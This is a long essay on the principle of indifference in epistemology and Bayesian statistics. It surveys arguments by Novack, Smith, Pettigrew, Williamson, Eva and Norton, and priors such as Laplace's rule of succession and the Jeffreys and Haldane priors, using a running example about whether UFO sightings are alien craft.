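Novack also defends the principle but thinks White gives up an equally plausible one, the ignorance principle: if someone is ignorant of everything that bears on which of two claims is true, they have no more reason to believe one than the other. To deny one of the symmetries, White must either reject the ignorance principle or hold that we know something relevant about the square, although the puzzle stipulates that we don't. Novack argues that a reason we can't detect is irrelevant to what we should believe now. Sherlock Holmes, for example, couldn't be faulted for ignoring traces of a culprit's DNA, since he had no way to detect them.

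Novack therefore accepts both symmetries and rejects transitivity, using an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson. A witness glimpses a getaway car, and the police show the witness colour samples two at a time. Samples 1 and 2 look identical, so the witness has no more reason to pick one than the other. The same is true of every neighbouring pair up to samples 999 and 1,000. But samples 1 and 1,000 look quite different, and the witness has more reason to pick sample 1.

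This shows that transitivity can fail over a long series of tiny differences. The philosopher Martin Smith points out that White needs transitivity to hold only in the square and cases like it. The square involves just two comparisons in a row, not a long series.

Novack grants that rejecting transitivity isn't enough, because a weaker principle, which he calls Heredity, brings the problem back. Suppose A and B can't both be true and someone leans toward neither. Suppose also that C is true whenever B is, and might be true even if B isn't. Under Heredity, this person must be more confident in C than in A. For the square, let A be "the side is under 1 foot", B "the area is between 1 and 2 square feet" and C "the area is between 1 and 4 square feet". Someone who leans toward neither A nor B must then lean toward C over A. But C means that the side is between 1 and 2 feet, and by the symmetry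 of lengths, they shouldn't favor that over a side under 1 foot.

So Novack rejects Heredity too. He imagines Descartes considering three claims: that the world is much as it seems, that a demon is deceiving him, and that some trickster is deceiving him, whether a demon, a goblin or a genie. Descartes leans neither way when he compares the normal world with the demon or with the trickster, even though the trickster claim can be true in more ways than the demon claim. Novack sees nothing irrational in this combination itself.

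In another example, a stranger is thinking of two claims, P and Q, that can't both be true but could both be false, and won't say what they are. Novack thinks it is permissible to lean neither way between P and not-P, or between Q and not-Q. In terms of probabilities, that would mean 1/2 for P and 1/2 for Q, which leaves zero probability that both are false.

However, the stranger has revealed something useful. Not-P is true if Q is true, and also if both claims are false, so if P and Q look equally good, there is a reason to favor not-P over P. Novack's position also requires him to deny that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. He can then keep the principle for the square, but it no longer implies that anyone should assign a probability of one half to anything.

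### Equal support and no comparison

Smith thinks the real problem is evidence that cannot be compared. A person can have "no more reason" to believe either of two claims because the evidence supports them equally, or because it gives no way to compare them. In one of his examples, someone is about to draw a marble from an urn and has no idea how the colours are distributed. They have no more reason to expect black than white, or white than black. The same seems true of black and white-7, a particular shade of white. But they have more reason to expect white than white-7, because every white-7 marble is white and some white marbles may be other shades.

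If the evidence supported black exactly as strongly as white, it would have to support black more strongly than white-7. Smith grants that someone could insist on this because white-7 is a narrower colour than black, but he finds that hard to maintain, since they have no reason to think that the mix of marbles reflects how wide each colour is. It is more natural to say that the support for black can't be compared with the support for white or white-7.

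This affects White's argument because equal support is transitive, or very nearly transitive, while being impossible to compare is not. If evidential symmetry includes claims that can't be compared, step 4 fails, so both symmetries can hold and the principle does give the square two probabilities. If it means only equal support, White's argument succeeds, but people who know nothing about the square can't use the principle, because ignorance doesn't give them equal support for any claims.

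Smith's diagnosis explains the examples better than White's or Novack's. What we know about coin tossing supports heads and tails equally. With the square, we had no evidence that supported the two lengths equally or the four areas equally, so we may have been wrong to look for a single false symmetry.

### Limiting the worst case

Another defence compares credences by their inaccuracy in the worst case, regardless of what the evidence supports. Pettigrew (2022) summarises this argument, which he had made earlier, in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error, also known as the Brier score. If c is the credence in "yes", the loss is (1 − c)² when the answer is yes and c² when it is no.

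| Credence in "yes" | Loss if yes | Loss if no | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A credence of 1/2 caps the loss at 1/4. A higher credence loses more than that if the answer is no, and a lower one does if the answer is yes. Pettigrew says that if you favor one possibility without evidence, you "risk greater inaccuracy than you need to risk" (quoted in Gallow 2023, *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*).

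Now divide the question about Sirius into life, planets without life, and no planets. Let the credences in these cases be c₁, c₂ and c₃, adding up to 1, and add together the squared errors for all three. If case i is the true one, the total loss is:

(1 − cᵢ)² + the squares of the other two credences = 1 − 2cᵢ + (c₁² + c₂² + c₃²)

The loss is greatest when the case with the lowest credence is true. That credence is at most 1/3, and the squares of the three credences add up to at least 1/3. The worst-case loss is therefore at least 1 − 2/3 + 1/3, or 2/3, and only equal credences of 1/3 keep it that low. Someone who keeps life at 1/2 and gives the other two cases 1/4 each risks a loss of 7/8.

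So the same reasoning leads to a credence of 1/2 in life when we list two cases and 1/3 when we list three. The answer depends on which credences we score. If we score only the credence in life, 1/2 remains the safest choice, however many ways there are for life to be absent. If we also score how the remaining credence is divided, 1/3 is safer. Pettigrew's argument starts from a fixed set of possible worlds, so we can't use it to decide how finely to divide them.

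The calculation also assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad. Suppose someone thinks that missing real alien visitors would be nine times as bad as believing in imaginary ones. The worst-case losses are equal when 9(1 − c)² = c², so c = 3/4. The cautious credence rises to 75% even though this person has no more evidence of aliens than anyone else.

Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, gives a version of the argument that takes evidence into account. He chooses the credence with the lowest worst-case expected loss across the chances of "yes" that the evidence allows. The loss is −k times the logarithm of the credence in the true answer, where k is a positive constant. With k = 1 and natural logarithms, the loss from a credence of 1/2 in "yes" is 0.69 whichever answer is true, while the loss from a credence of 1/10 is 2.30 if the answer is yes. But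 if the evidence shows that the chance of "yes" is at most 10%, the safest credence is 10%, with a worst-case expected loss of about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a credence of 1/2.

Williamson distinguishes three versions of the principle. The weakest requires equal credences only when there is no evidence, and a stronger one requires them whenever the evidence supports all the basic possibilities equally. The strongest, which his argument supports, requires them whenever they are consistent with the evidence. If all we know is that the chance of "yes" is between 40% and 90%, the strongest version requires a credence of 50%, although most of the range lies above that. White's principle doesn't require this, because the evidence doesn't support "yes" and "no" equally.

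Williamson's partition is the finite list of the most detailed possibilities that a person can express in their own language. These possibilities get equal probabilities if the evidence leaves every chance open. For a single sighting, someone who can express only "alien craft" and "something else" would then give "alien craft" 1/2. Someone who divides "something else" into balloons, satellites and other ordinary objects has four possibilities and would give "alien craft" 1/4.

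Williamson also thinks the argument works better as advice about avoiding losses than as a rule about accuracy. On his account of evidentialism, a belief is epistemically rational if and only if it is compatible with the evidence. The principle of indifference requires much more, so he justifies it by the consequences of acting on our beliefs. This is nearly the opposite of White's view that the evidence itself requires equal credences. If Williamson is right, a 50% credence in alien visitors may be a cautious choice for someone who doesn't know which decisions they will face, but the evidence doesn't require it.

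### Caution, chances and learning

Gallow notes that the worst-case arguments don't depend on what the possibilities are about, so they support more than just White's principle. They imply that a person without evidence should give the same credence to every complete description of the world they can express, including descriptions that mention chances.

Gallow proves that this conflicts with deferring to chances, if outcomes can depart from what the chances lead us to expect. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 90% or 10%, and someone will toss it once. Equal treatment gives each of the four combinations of chance and outcome a credence of 1/4. The credence in heads, given that the chance of heads is 90%, is then 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 1/2, when it should be 90%. White can avoid this result by denying that "the chance of heads is 90% and the coin lands heads" is symmetric with "the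 chance of heads is 90% and the coin lands tails".

Carnap's objection about learning from experience also applies to Pettigrew's extreme caution. *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) argues that if such learning should be possible, we have grounds for rejecting the rule that prevents it. Pettigrew also considers rules that average the worst case with the best case. These allow some learning, but the same article argues that it is not the kind we would expect.

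### Comparisons without numbers

Eva drops numerical probabilities instead of changing how we choose them. A person can be more confident in p than in q, or equally confident in both, without having a precise credence in either. The obvious translation of the principle into these terms is that, without evidence, we should be equally confident in every case of a partition. Norton had noted that this version can be applied to several partitions at once without contradiction.

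Eva thinks the advice is bad. For the faces of van Fraassen's cubes, it makes a person equally confident that the area is between 1 and 2 square feet and that it is between 1 and 4. Suppose this person can choose between a free ticket that pays $1,000,000 if the area is between 1 and 2, and a one-cent ticket that pays the same amount if the area is between 1 and 4. Because they are equally confident in the two claims, they would turn down a much better ticket to save a cent.

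Under Eva's preferred version, we should not compare the cases without evidence, even to judge them equal. We can then refuse to compare the two lengths, or any two of the four areas, and still be more confident in "between 1 and 4" than in "between 1 and 2".

He proves that this advice fixes a unique starting point for someone with no evidence about any partition: they are at least as confident in q as in p exactly when p logically implies q. The proof needs one extra condition, that anyone at least as confident in p as in q must be at least as confident in not-q as in not-p. Suppose the person ranks q at least as high as p, although p doesn't imply q. Then "p and not q" is possible. By the extra condition, not-p ranks at least as high as not-q. And not-q ranks at least as high as "p and not q", which implies it. So not-p ranks at least as high as "p and not q". But these two are separate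 cases of a partition, so the person shouldn't have compared them.

Eva argues that someone who starts this way can still learn. After learning e, they compare "e and p" with "e and q". For example, the marbles in an urn might be either all green or only a tenth green, and we start with no comparison between the two hypotheses. Eva says that "all are green, and I draw green" is more plausible than "a tenth are green, and I draw green", so after drawing a green marble we should be more confident that all are green.

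But logic doesn't supply that judgment, so someone whose ordering contains only logical relations won't have it. Someone who does make the judgment must give "all are green" more than a tenth of the credence they give "only a tenth are green", which means more than 1/11. That may be reasonable for an urn. For the UFO hypothesis, evidence ten times as likely if some UFOs are alien would make "some are" more plausible than "none are" only for someone who already gave "some are" a credence above 1/11, which is far higher than Sandberg's prior of one in a billion.

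### When the evidence permits several answers

Philosophers also disagree about whether the same evidence can make more than one credence fully rational. Permissivists think it can, while impermissivists think it always makes exactly one fully rational. Novack argues that, given some modest assumptions, the principle of indifference is equivalent to a form of impermissivism, because someone who can rationally lean toward either of two symmetric claims doesn't have to give them equal probabilities.

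Liu's *How to be indifferent* offers one guide for permissivists, who argue that evidence can leave several credences open, and another for impermissivists, who argue that it can't. Each guide builds on that camp's own arguments. Liu concludes that the partition problem is one instance of a general challenge that both camps already know. For the square, a permissivist could accept either a flat prior over lengths or a flat prior over areas as a starting point, as long as nobody uses both at once. An impermissivist could reply that only one credence is right, even if we struggle to identify it. *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's own defence of indifference fails, as do four of his arguments against permissivism.

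Neither approach establishes 50% as the right credence for UFOs. If every way of dividing the question is an acceptable starting point, almost any credence is too, and one half has no special standing. If only one credence is right, showing that it is one half takes a further argument.

Sometimes it is easy to argue that the evidence supports both answers equally. Novack gives the example of whether the number of molecules in the Sun at this instant is even. Adding one molecule changes the answer, and nothing we know about the Sun favors even numbers over odd ones, so one half is the right credence. To justify one half for the UFO hypothesis, a person would have to show that what they know about the distances between stars, the origin of life and past sightings supports "some are alien craft" exactly as strongly as "none are". If it does, learning that one more famous video showed a balloon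 should move their credence slightly below 50%. If their credence is still 50% after ten such videos, they were probably using the number to mean "I don't know".

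## Priors over an unknown rate

A person whose credence stays at 50% whatever the next ten videos show can't learn from them. Statisticians avoid this by putting a prior on the unknown rate p, the chance that each trial gives "yes", and updating it with Bayes' rule after each result. Credence shifts toward the values of p that made the results more likely. The credence in "yes" on the next trial is then the average of p over the updated distribution.

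Laplace's best-known example was the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of recorded history and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again tomorrow (Zabell, 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). People have ridiculed this calculation ever since, often without quoting the next sentence, where he adds that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what causes the days and seasons. He meant the calculation to show only how much repetition alone supports an event's happening again.

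### Imagined successes and failures

The usual priors for an unknown rate belong to the Beta family. Each has two positive numbers, a and b, and a density proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1)

If the unknown rate p has a beta prior with parameters a and b, its mean is a/(a+b). The density is flat if a and b are both 1, has a narrow peak if both are large, and is highest near 0 and 1 if both are below 1.

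Suppose n trials then give s successes. For a given p, the probability of those results in that order is p^s × (1−p)^(n−s). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior density, and the exponents add up:

p^(a+s−1) × (1−p)^(b+n−s−1)

This is another Beta density, with a+s in place of a and b+n−s in place of b. The credence in success on the next trial is therefore

(a+s) / (a+b+n)

So a and b work like counts of successes and failures in imaginary trials. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, write the result as a weighted average of the prior average and the observed frequency, with a weight of n/(a+b+n) on the observed frequency. Suppose two people start at one half, one with a = b = 1 and the other with a = b = 50, and both see three successes in ten trials. The first moves to 4/12, or 33%, while the second moves only to 53/110, or 48%.

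### The rule of succession

Setting a and b to 1 gives Laplace's formula, (s+1)/(n+2), known as the rule of succession. It also follows directly from a uniform prior. The average of p after s successes in n trials is

∫ p^(s+1) (1−p)^(n−s) dp / ∫ p^s (1−p)^(n−s) dp

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For whole numbers j and k, the integral of p^j (1−p)^k is j! k! / (j+k+1)!, so the ratio is

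[(s+1)! (n−s)! / (n+2)!] × [(n+1)! / (s! (n−s)!)] = (s+1)/(n+2)

Keynes objected to putting a prior on an unknown probability. Robert (2010), in *Reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability*, explains that Keynes didn't believe an unknown probability had any value for a prior to describe. Keynes argued that if we don't know a probability, we don't know the probability that it has any particular value either, which leads to an infinite regress.

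A finite version of the rule avoids this objection. Suppose an urn holds N balls, each black or white. The only unknown is the number of black balls, so there is no need to speak of an unknown probability. If we give equal credence to every possible number from 0 to N, and s of the first n balls drawn without replacement are black, the credence that the next is black is again (s+1)/(n+2), whatever the size of the urn. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier found this in 1799, and the philosopher C. D. Broad found it again in 1918. Zabell shows that the two versions agree because both give credence 1/(n+1) to each possible number of successes in the first n trials, as Carnap did with two draws from an urn.

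The finite version also shows how strongly the uniform prior favors a claim that begins with "some". If the first m balls are all white, the credence that all N are white is (m+1)/(N+1). Suppose 1,000 unexplained sightings are on file. Before any are investigated, a person with a uniform prior over the rate gives each sighting a one-half chance of being an alien craft, and has a credence of 1,000/1,001 that at least one of them is. Investigators then pick 100 at random and find an ordinary cause for every one. The person's credence that all 1,000 are ordinary is still only 101/1,001, or about 10%. They are about 90% confident that at least one of the other 900 is an alien craft, although they give each of those a chance of only about 1%.

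### The Jeffreys prior

Flat priors over p and over its logarithm gave different answers to the same question. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys looked for a recipe that would give the same probabilities on any scale. For a single yes-or-no trial, it works as follows:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability of each result: ln p for "yes" and ln(1−p) for "no".
2. Find how fast each logarithm changes as p changes. The slopes are 1/p and −1/(1−p).
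3. Square the slopes and average them, weighting each by the probability of its result. This gives p × 1/p² + (1−p) × 1/(1−p)², which simplifies to 1/[p(1−p)].
4. Take the square root and divide by π, so that the total area is 1.

The average in step 3 is the Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher. It measures how well a trial can distinguish p from values very close to it. The finished prior is

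f(p) = 1 / (π √(p(1−p)))

The Jeffreys prior is the Beta density with a = b = 1/2, which rises steeply at both ends. Under this prior, the probability that p is below one in a thousand is about 2%, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior.

The choice of scale doesn't matter. Let θ be any other smooth description of p, such as its logarithm or the odds. By the chain rule, the slope of the log-likelihood along θ is its slope along p multiplied by dp/dθ. The Fisher information is an average of squared slopes, so it is multiplied by (dp/dθ)², and its square root by |dp/dθ|. The change-of-variable formula uses the same factor to convert a prior on p into one on θ. Applying the recipe to θ therefore gives the same prior as applying it to p and then converting the answer.

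The density still changes shape from one scale to another, and it is flat only on the scale of the angle whose squared sine is p. But any given claim, such as "p is below one in a thousand", has the same probability on every scale, a consistency that flat priors lacked.

However, the recipe depends on the planned experiment. If investigators plan to examine sightings until they find the first alien craft, instead of examining a fixed number, they should expect to need 1/p trials. The Fisher information is then 1/p times as large as for a single trial, or 1/[p²(1−p)], and the prior is proportional to 1/[p√(1−p)], which has an infinite area near p = 0. If we cut the prior off at one in a million, the first sighting has about a 13% chance of being alien, and if we cut it off at one in a trillion, about 7%, compared with 50% for a fixed number of trials. It seems odd that a plan for when to stop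 should affect this probability before anyone has examined a sighting.

Jeffreys came to see such priors more as conventions than as unique descriptions of ignorance. Statisticians have since extended his method in many ways, but Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, finds that they still don't agree on which default priors are right, or whether any are.

### Haldane's prior and the unlabelled jar

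The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a more extreme prior in 1932, with a density proportional to 1/[p(1−p)]. It corresponds to a = b = 0, so there are no imagined trials. After at least one success and one failure, the credence in success on the next trial is the observed frequency, s/n. But the area under the curve is infinite, so before any data it isn't a probability distribution, and statisticians call such a prior improper.

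Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, argues for Haldane's prior with the example of a chemist who finds an unlabelled jar and has no idea whether the compound dissolves in water. One small sample dissolves, and the chemist immediately concludes that every sample will. Under the rule of succession, the next sample has only a 2/3 chance of dissolving, and there is almost no chance that all samples will. Jaynes thinks the chemist is right, and concludes that a prior for complete ignorance should put far more weight near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does.

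Jaynes's derivation starts from the requirement that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He imagines a large crowd whose members have read different newspapers and hold every kind of opinion about the chance of success. Everyone then receives the same new piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each person's odds by some factor k, so a person at p moves to

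kp / (1 − p + kp)

Jaynes calls the crowd completely ignorant if the evidence changes individual opinions but leaves the overall distribution of opinion unchanged. Multiplying everyone's odds by k shifts their log-odds, ln[p/(1−p)], by ln k. Only a flat distribution stays the same under every such shift. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to p is 1/[p(1−p)], so a flat density over the log-odds becomes Haldane's prior over p.

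I think the weak step in Jaynes's argument is the move from a crowd to a single person. Each member of the crowd has a credence in success, which should change with new evidence, whereas a physical rate, such as the share of samples that dissolve, stays the same whatever anyone learns. Jaynes admits that a "probability of a probability" is a conceptual difficulty and introduces the crowd to avoid it, but it isn't clear why one person's uncertainty about a fixed rate should have the same distribution as a crowd's credences.

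Jaynes also shows that updating Haldane's prior on one success and one failure produces exactly the uniform prior. He concludes that the uniform prior suits someone who already knows that both results are physically possible, while Haldane's prior suits someone who does not yet know this. The UFO question belongs to the second case, because nobody knows whether an alien craft can appear in our skies.

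Haldane's prior gives no probability of a yes before there are any data. To get one, we have to exclude rates close to 0 and 1, and the result depends on the limits we choose. If the rate p lies between one in a million and 999,999 in a million, the probability is one half. If the upper limit is 999 in a thousand instead, it is one third.

### Straws, darts and spinners

Jaynes's general method is to list the changes that would leave a problem the same, then look for a prior that those changes don't affect. He calls such a set of changes a transformation group. He describes the method as indifference between problems, which he thinks is safer than indifference between events because the wording of the problem determines which changes are allowed.

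He applied the method to Bertrand's chord, where three ways of picking a random chord give probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 that it is longer than the triangle's side. Bertrand never specifies the circle's orientation, size or position, so Jaynes requires an answer that doesn't depend on them. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, goes through the solution in three steps:

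1. Turning the circle must change nothing, so the chord's midpoint is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre.
2. Changing the size must change nothing. In a circle of radius R, the probability that the midpoint is within a distance r of the centre must then be (r/R)^m for some positive number m. The chord is longer than the side when r is less than R/2, which has a probability of (1/2)^m.
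3. Moving the circle must change nothing. Jaynes pictures long straws falling on the floor. If the circle moves a little, the distance from its centre changes by the same amount for all parallel straws on the same side of it. Only a flat distribution over distance survives this, so m = 1 and the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes tested the result by throwing straws at a circle on the floor, and the chords fitted it.

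Drory argues that the third step had already assumed the chords come from thrown straws, so the straws helped produce the answer as well as confirm it. Suppose we throw darts instead, and each dart marks the midpoint of a chord. When the circle moves, the dart stays where it landed and becomes the midpoint of a different chord. A distribution that stays the same when the circle moves must then be uniform over area, so m = 2 and the answer is 1/4.

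Drory gets Bertrand's 1/3 in a similar way. Someone stands at the centre of the circle, spins a needle and walks where it points until they reach the edge. There they spin it again and draw a line along it. The problem doesn't specify which way they face before either spin, so both angles must have flat distributions, which gives 1/3. The circle's size and position impose no further conditions on the angles.

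All three methods respect the same symmetries. Drory concludes that transformation groups are useful for working out a distribution once we know how the chord is selected, but that they can't select the method for us. His objection seems decisive for the chord. It also casts doubt on the jar, where Jaynes had to decide that the change that matters is everyone receiving the same evidence. A person who cared only about swapping the names "success" and "failure" would have a much smaller group of changes, and both the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior would pass the test. (Jaynes himself notes that a group with too few changes determines the prior only in part.)

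### When every trial has failed

The choice between these priors matters most when no trial has succeeded. The table gives the probability that the next trial will be the first success.

| Prior | a and b | No trials yet | After 1 failure | After 10 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/102 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/22 | 1/202 |
| Haldane | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

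The zeros for Haldane's prior are limits. After failures alone, the area under the curve is still infinite, but as a and b approach 0, so does the probability of success on the next trial. In the limit, one failure rules out success forever, just as one dissolved sample convinces the chemist about the whole jar.

Keynes thought the 1/3 in the first row was absurd. In a passage that Robert quotes, he asks who could suppose that a purely hypothetical event, however complex, still has a probability of at least 1/3 after failing to occur on its only opportunity. In *A Treatise on Probability* he adds that he sees no justification for treating all values of the rate as equally likely in the first place. (Robert also points out that Keynes's own formula for a run of male births matches Haldane's prior, eleven years before Haldane published it.)

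His complaint is even stronger if we apply the rule to several events at once. Suppose the first sighting we examine turns out to be a balloon. "Alien craft", "secret aircraft", "time machine" and "ghost" have each been wrong once, so the rule gives each a probability of 1/3 for the next sighting. These add up to 4/3, but a sighting can have only one of these causes, so the total can't exceed 1.

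Statisticians can repair this by spreading credence evenly over all the ways of dividing the sightings among k kinds of cause. The next sighting is then of a given kind with probability (s+1)/(n+k), where s is the number of past sightings of that kind and n is the total number of past sightings. With five kinds and one past sighting, a balloon, the probability that the next is a balloon is 1/3 and the probability of each other kind is 1/6, which adds up to 1. But before any sighting, each kind gets 1/5, and a longer list would give each kind less, so the probabilities still depend on how the causes are divided. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, prefers this uniform prior for problems with several kinds of outcome, and argues that a rival "overall objective" prior is inadequate when some kinds have a count of zero.

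Medical researchers often get zero counts, for example when none of the first hundred patients has had a feared side effect. A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives 3/n as an upper 95% limit for the rate after n trials without an event. It comes from solving (1−p)^n = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 100 patients, the limit is about 3%. The uniform prior gives a similar limit of 2.9%, but the Jeffreys prior gives 1.9%.

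Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) deal specifically with the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), they support the uniform prior, also called the Bayes-Laplace prior, over the other priors meant to carry little information. One reason to be wary of the Jeffreys prior here is that its density grows without limit as p approaches 0. When every trial has failed, the data already favor very low rates, and the Jeffreys prior pushes the estimate even lower.

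*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* instead recommends a prior that uses whatever people know, because priors meant to carry little information can lead to conflicting conclusions about zero counts. It also warns that choosing a high upper limit or an uninformative prior to be safe can backfire in later calculations. For example, a hospital that treats 3% as the actual rate of a side effect might reject a drug that is safer than the one it already uses.

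This advice seems right for the UFO question, because when s is zero the result depends on a, however large n is. The probability of a first success is a/(a+b+n), which is close to a/n after many failures. The imagined failures, b, then hardly matter, but the numerator still consists entirely of imagined successes. The uniform prior therefore gives about twice the probability that the Jeffreys prior does, whether there have been a hundred failures or a million. More data normally make two people with different priors agree, but if every trial fails, they agree only that the probability is small. Someone who starts with a = 0.001 instead of a = 1 will always give a probability about a thousand times smaller.

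### Where the one half comes from

For a question with no past trials, only the first column of the table matters. Every proper prior that treats "yes" and "no" alike gives "yes" the same probability, 1/2. Such a prior has the same density at p as at 1−p, so the average of p equals the average of 1−p. The two averages add up to 1, so each is 1/2.

Any beta prior with a = b gives "yes" a credence of one half before the first trial. With a = b = 100, one failure lowers that credence only to 49.8%. With a = b = 0.01, one failure lowers it to about 1%. Two people can therefore give the same answer before the first trial while holding very different beliefs about the rate and learning at very different speeds.

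Jeffreys's rule gives 50% for a fixed number of trials because swapping "yes" and "no" leaves the Fisher information unchanged. Invariance under reparametrisation isn't enough to produce that figure, since the rule is equally invariant for investigators who stop at the first alien craft and doesn't give them 50%. Their prior lacks the symmetry between "yes" and "no", as does the log-uniform prior, which gave about 7%. So anyone who uses a symmetric prior to justify 50% has assumed that "yes" and "no" are interchangeable, and the calculus adds nothing to that assumption.

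Zabell calls the rule of succession's reliance on the principle of indifference its Achilles's heel. Applied to the sunrise, it makes the sun as likely as not to rise before anyone has seen a dawn. The assumption is reasonable for the colours of balls in an urn, but "alien craft" and "anything else" fail Swanson's test of swapping names. (It is also unclear what should count as a trial when the event has never happened.)

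A uniform prior makes the UFO hypothesis almost certain, as in the example of the 1,000 files. We can avoid this by putting a credence of w on a rate of exactly zero and spreading the rest evenly over the other rates. With w = 1/2, the first sighting has a 1/4 chance of being alien. If 100 sightings picked at random from the 1,000 then turn out to be ordinary, the credence that any of the other 900 is alien falls to about 0.9%, compared with 90% under the uniform prior. This is much more sensible, but w is our credence that no sighting is ever alien, so we have to choose a credence for the yes-or-no question before we can write down the prior over the rate.

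## The case against a single number

Someone asked to choose w, their credence that no sighting is ever alien, might reply that they have no number. Norton thinks this reply is right for someone completely ignorant, and he blames the paradoxes on the assumption that ignorance must be represented by a probability.

### One value for everything

Keynes's example of a man who lives in France, Great Britain or Ireland shows how the argument works. Someone with no reason to favor any of the three believes each to the same degree, *I*, which need not be a number. If Great Britain and Ireland are merged into "the British Isles", the person has no reason to favor either France or the British Isles, so these two also get equal degrees. Since France is on both lists, that degree is still *I*. The British Isles therefore have the same degree as Great Britain, which is only part of them. If the degree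 *I* were a probability, the British Isles would have probability *I* + *I*. That equals *I* only if *I* is zero, and then the probabilities of the three countries would add up to 0 instead of 1.

Norton keeps the principle of indifference but rejects the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add. He holds that in complete ignorance, every contingent claim (one that logic neither guarantees nor rules out) gets the same value, and so does each of its contingent parts.

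A critic could object that a list of two cases differs from a list of three, and that only one of them deserves equal treatment. Norton's second argument therefore doesn't merge any cases. Imagine two code books for messages about "land" and "sea", which could both be true. Message 6 means "sea" in one book and "not sea" in the other, and the second book replaces every other message with its negation too. A completely ignorant person has the same confidence in each contingent message whichever book applies, so a claim and its negation have the same value. Norton adds only that nobody should believe a claim less than something that implies it:

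1. "Sea" implies "land or sea", so "land or sea" has at least the value of "sea".
2. "Neither land nor sea" implies "not sea", so "not sea" has at least the value of "neither".
3. "Neither" has the same value as its negation, "land or sea", and "not sea" has the same value as "sea". By step 2, then, "sea" has at least the value of "land or sea".
4. The two values are therefore equal.

Norton also uses Jaynes's method of symmetries to argue against probability. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. We could describe the same quantity by y = 1 − x, or by z = 1 − √(2x − x²). Each also runs from 0 to 1, and applying either formula twice gives back x, so neither description looks any different from the original. If y must have the same distribution as x, then x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. If z must also have that distribution, x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.134.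 Both can hold only if there is no probability between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument with values other than 0.5 removes the probability from the rest of the range.

This is a good argument that no probability distribution describes complete ignorance. The statistics paper *Frameworks for prior-free posterior probabilistic inference* (2014) also concludes that no Bayesian prior can represent it. But Norton's alternative is hard to use. He grants that his ignorance value doesn't add like a probability or update by Bayes' rule, though he thinks it suits some indeterministic physical systems. A person in this state of ignorance would also think a ticket on "the British Isles" no better than the same ticket on "Great Britain". Eva raised the same objection to judging every case equally likely.

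### A committee of probabilities

Many philosophers and statisticians make a smaller change. They use imprecise credences, which replace the single probability with a set of probabilities. They often picture the set as a committee whose members each have an exact credence in every claim and update it by Bayes' rule. The person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' credences in rain run from 20% to 60%, the person is more confident in rain than in an event with a 10% chance, but has no settled view on whether rain is more likely than not.

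The philosopher James M. Joyce argues for imprecise credences on the ground that beliefs shouldn't be more definite than the evidence. He calls them "the proper response to unspecific evidence", in a passage Elga quotes in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. But he accepts a single number in some cases. If a coin is picked at random from an urn in which every coin biased toward heads has a partner equally biased toward tails, it could have any bias, but the known symmetry justifies a credence of exactly one half in heads. For a coin we know nothing about, Joyce would use an imprecise credence that includes every value between 0 and 1.

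Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, shows that a single probability leaves out how surprising it should be to learn that a claim is true. If someone thinks *The Tempest* could have any of 20,000 word counts, indifference gives each a probability of 1 in 20,000. The same person might give an equally low probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*. Learning that he did should astonish them far more than learning that the play has exactly 16,633 words, which should not astonish them at all.

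Spreading credence evenly can also produce confident predictions from almost no evidence. In one version of the doomsday argument, r is a person's place in the order of all human births and N is the number of humans who will ever live. Indifference gives each place a probability of 1/N. With a prior for N proportional to 1/N, Bayes' rule gives N a density of r/N² above r. Only 5% of the probability lies above 20r, so the person, knowing only their own place, is 95% sure that fewer than 20r humans will ever live. When Benétreau-Dupin replaces the single prior with an infinite set of priors, the argument no longer yields this prediction.

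Benétreau-Dupin also argues that sets of probabilities meet most of Norton's demands. Norton wants a representation of ignorance that doesn't add up like a probability, isn't a point on a single scale, doesn't change when we redescribe the possibilities, and treats a claim and its negation alike. The set of all probability functions meets all four demands, but it makes learning impossible, so Benétreau-Dupin prefers smaller sets. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is true. A smaller set could contain one function that gives A 90% and the others 5% each, and two more that favor B and C in the same way. This set treats the three claims alike, and its members disagree about whether each claim is more likely than its negation.

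But every member of the set still gives "A or B" a higher credence than A alone, which Norton doesn't allow. To avoid this, Benétreau-Dupin needs a strict rule that we prefer one claim to another only if the lowest credence in the first exceeds the highest in the second. Here the lowest credence in "A or B" is 10% and the highest in A is 90%, so we would not prefer "A or B". He admits that the rule is often too demanding. It would be better to drop Norton's requirement, since a ticket on "A or B" really is better than a ticket on A.

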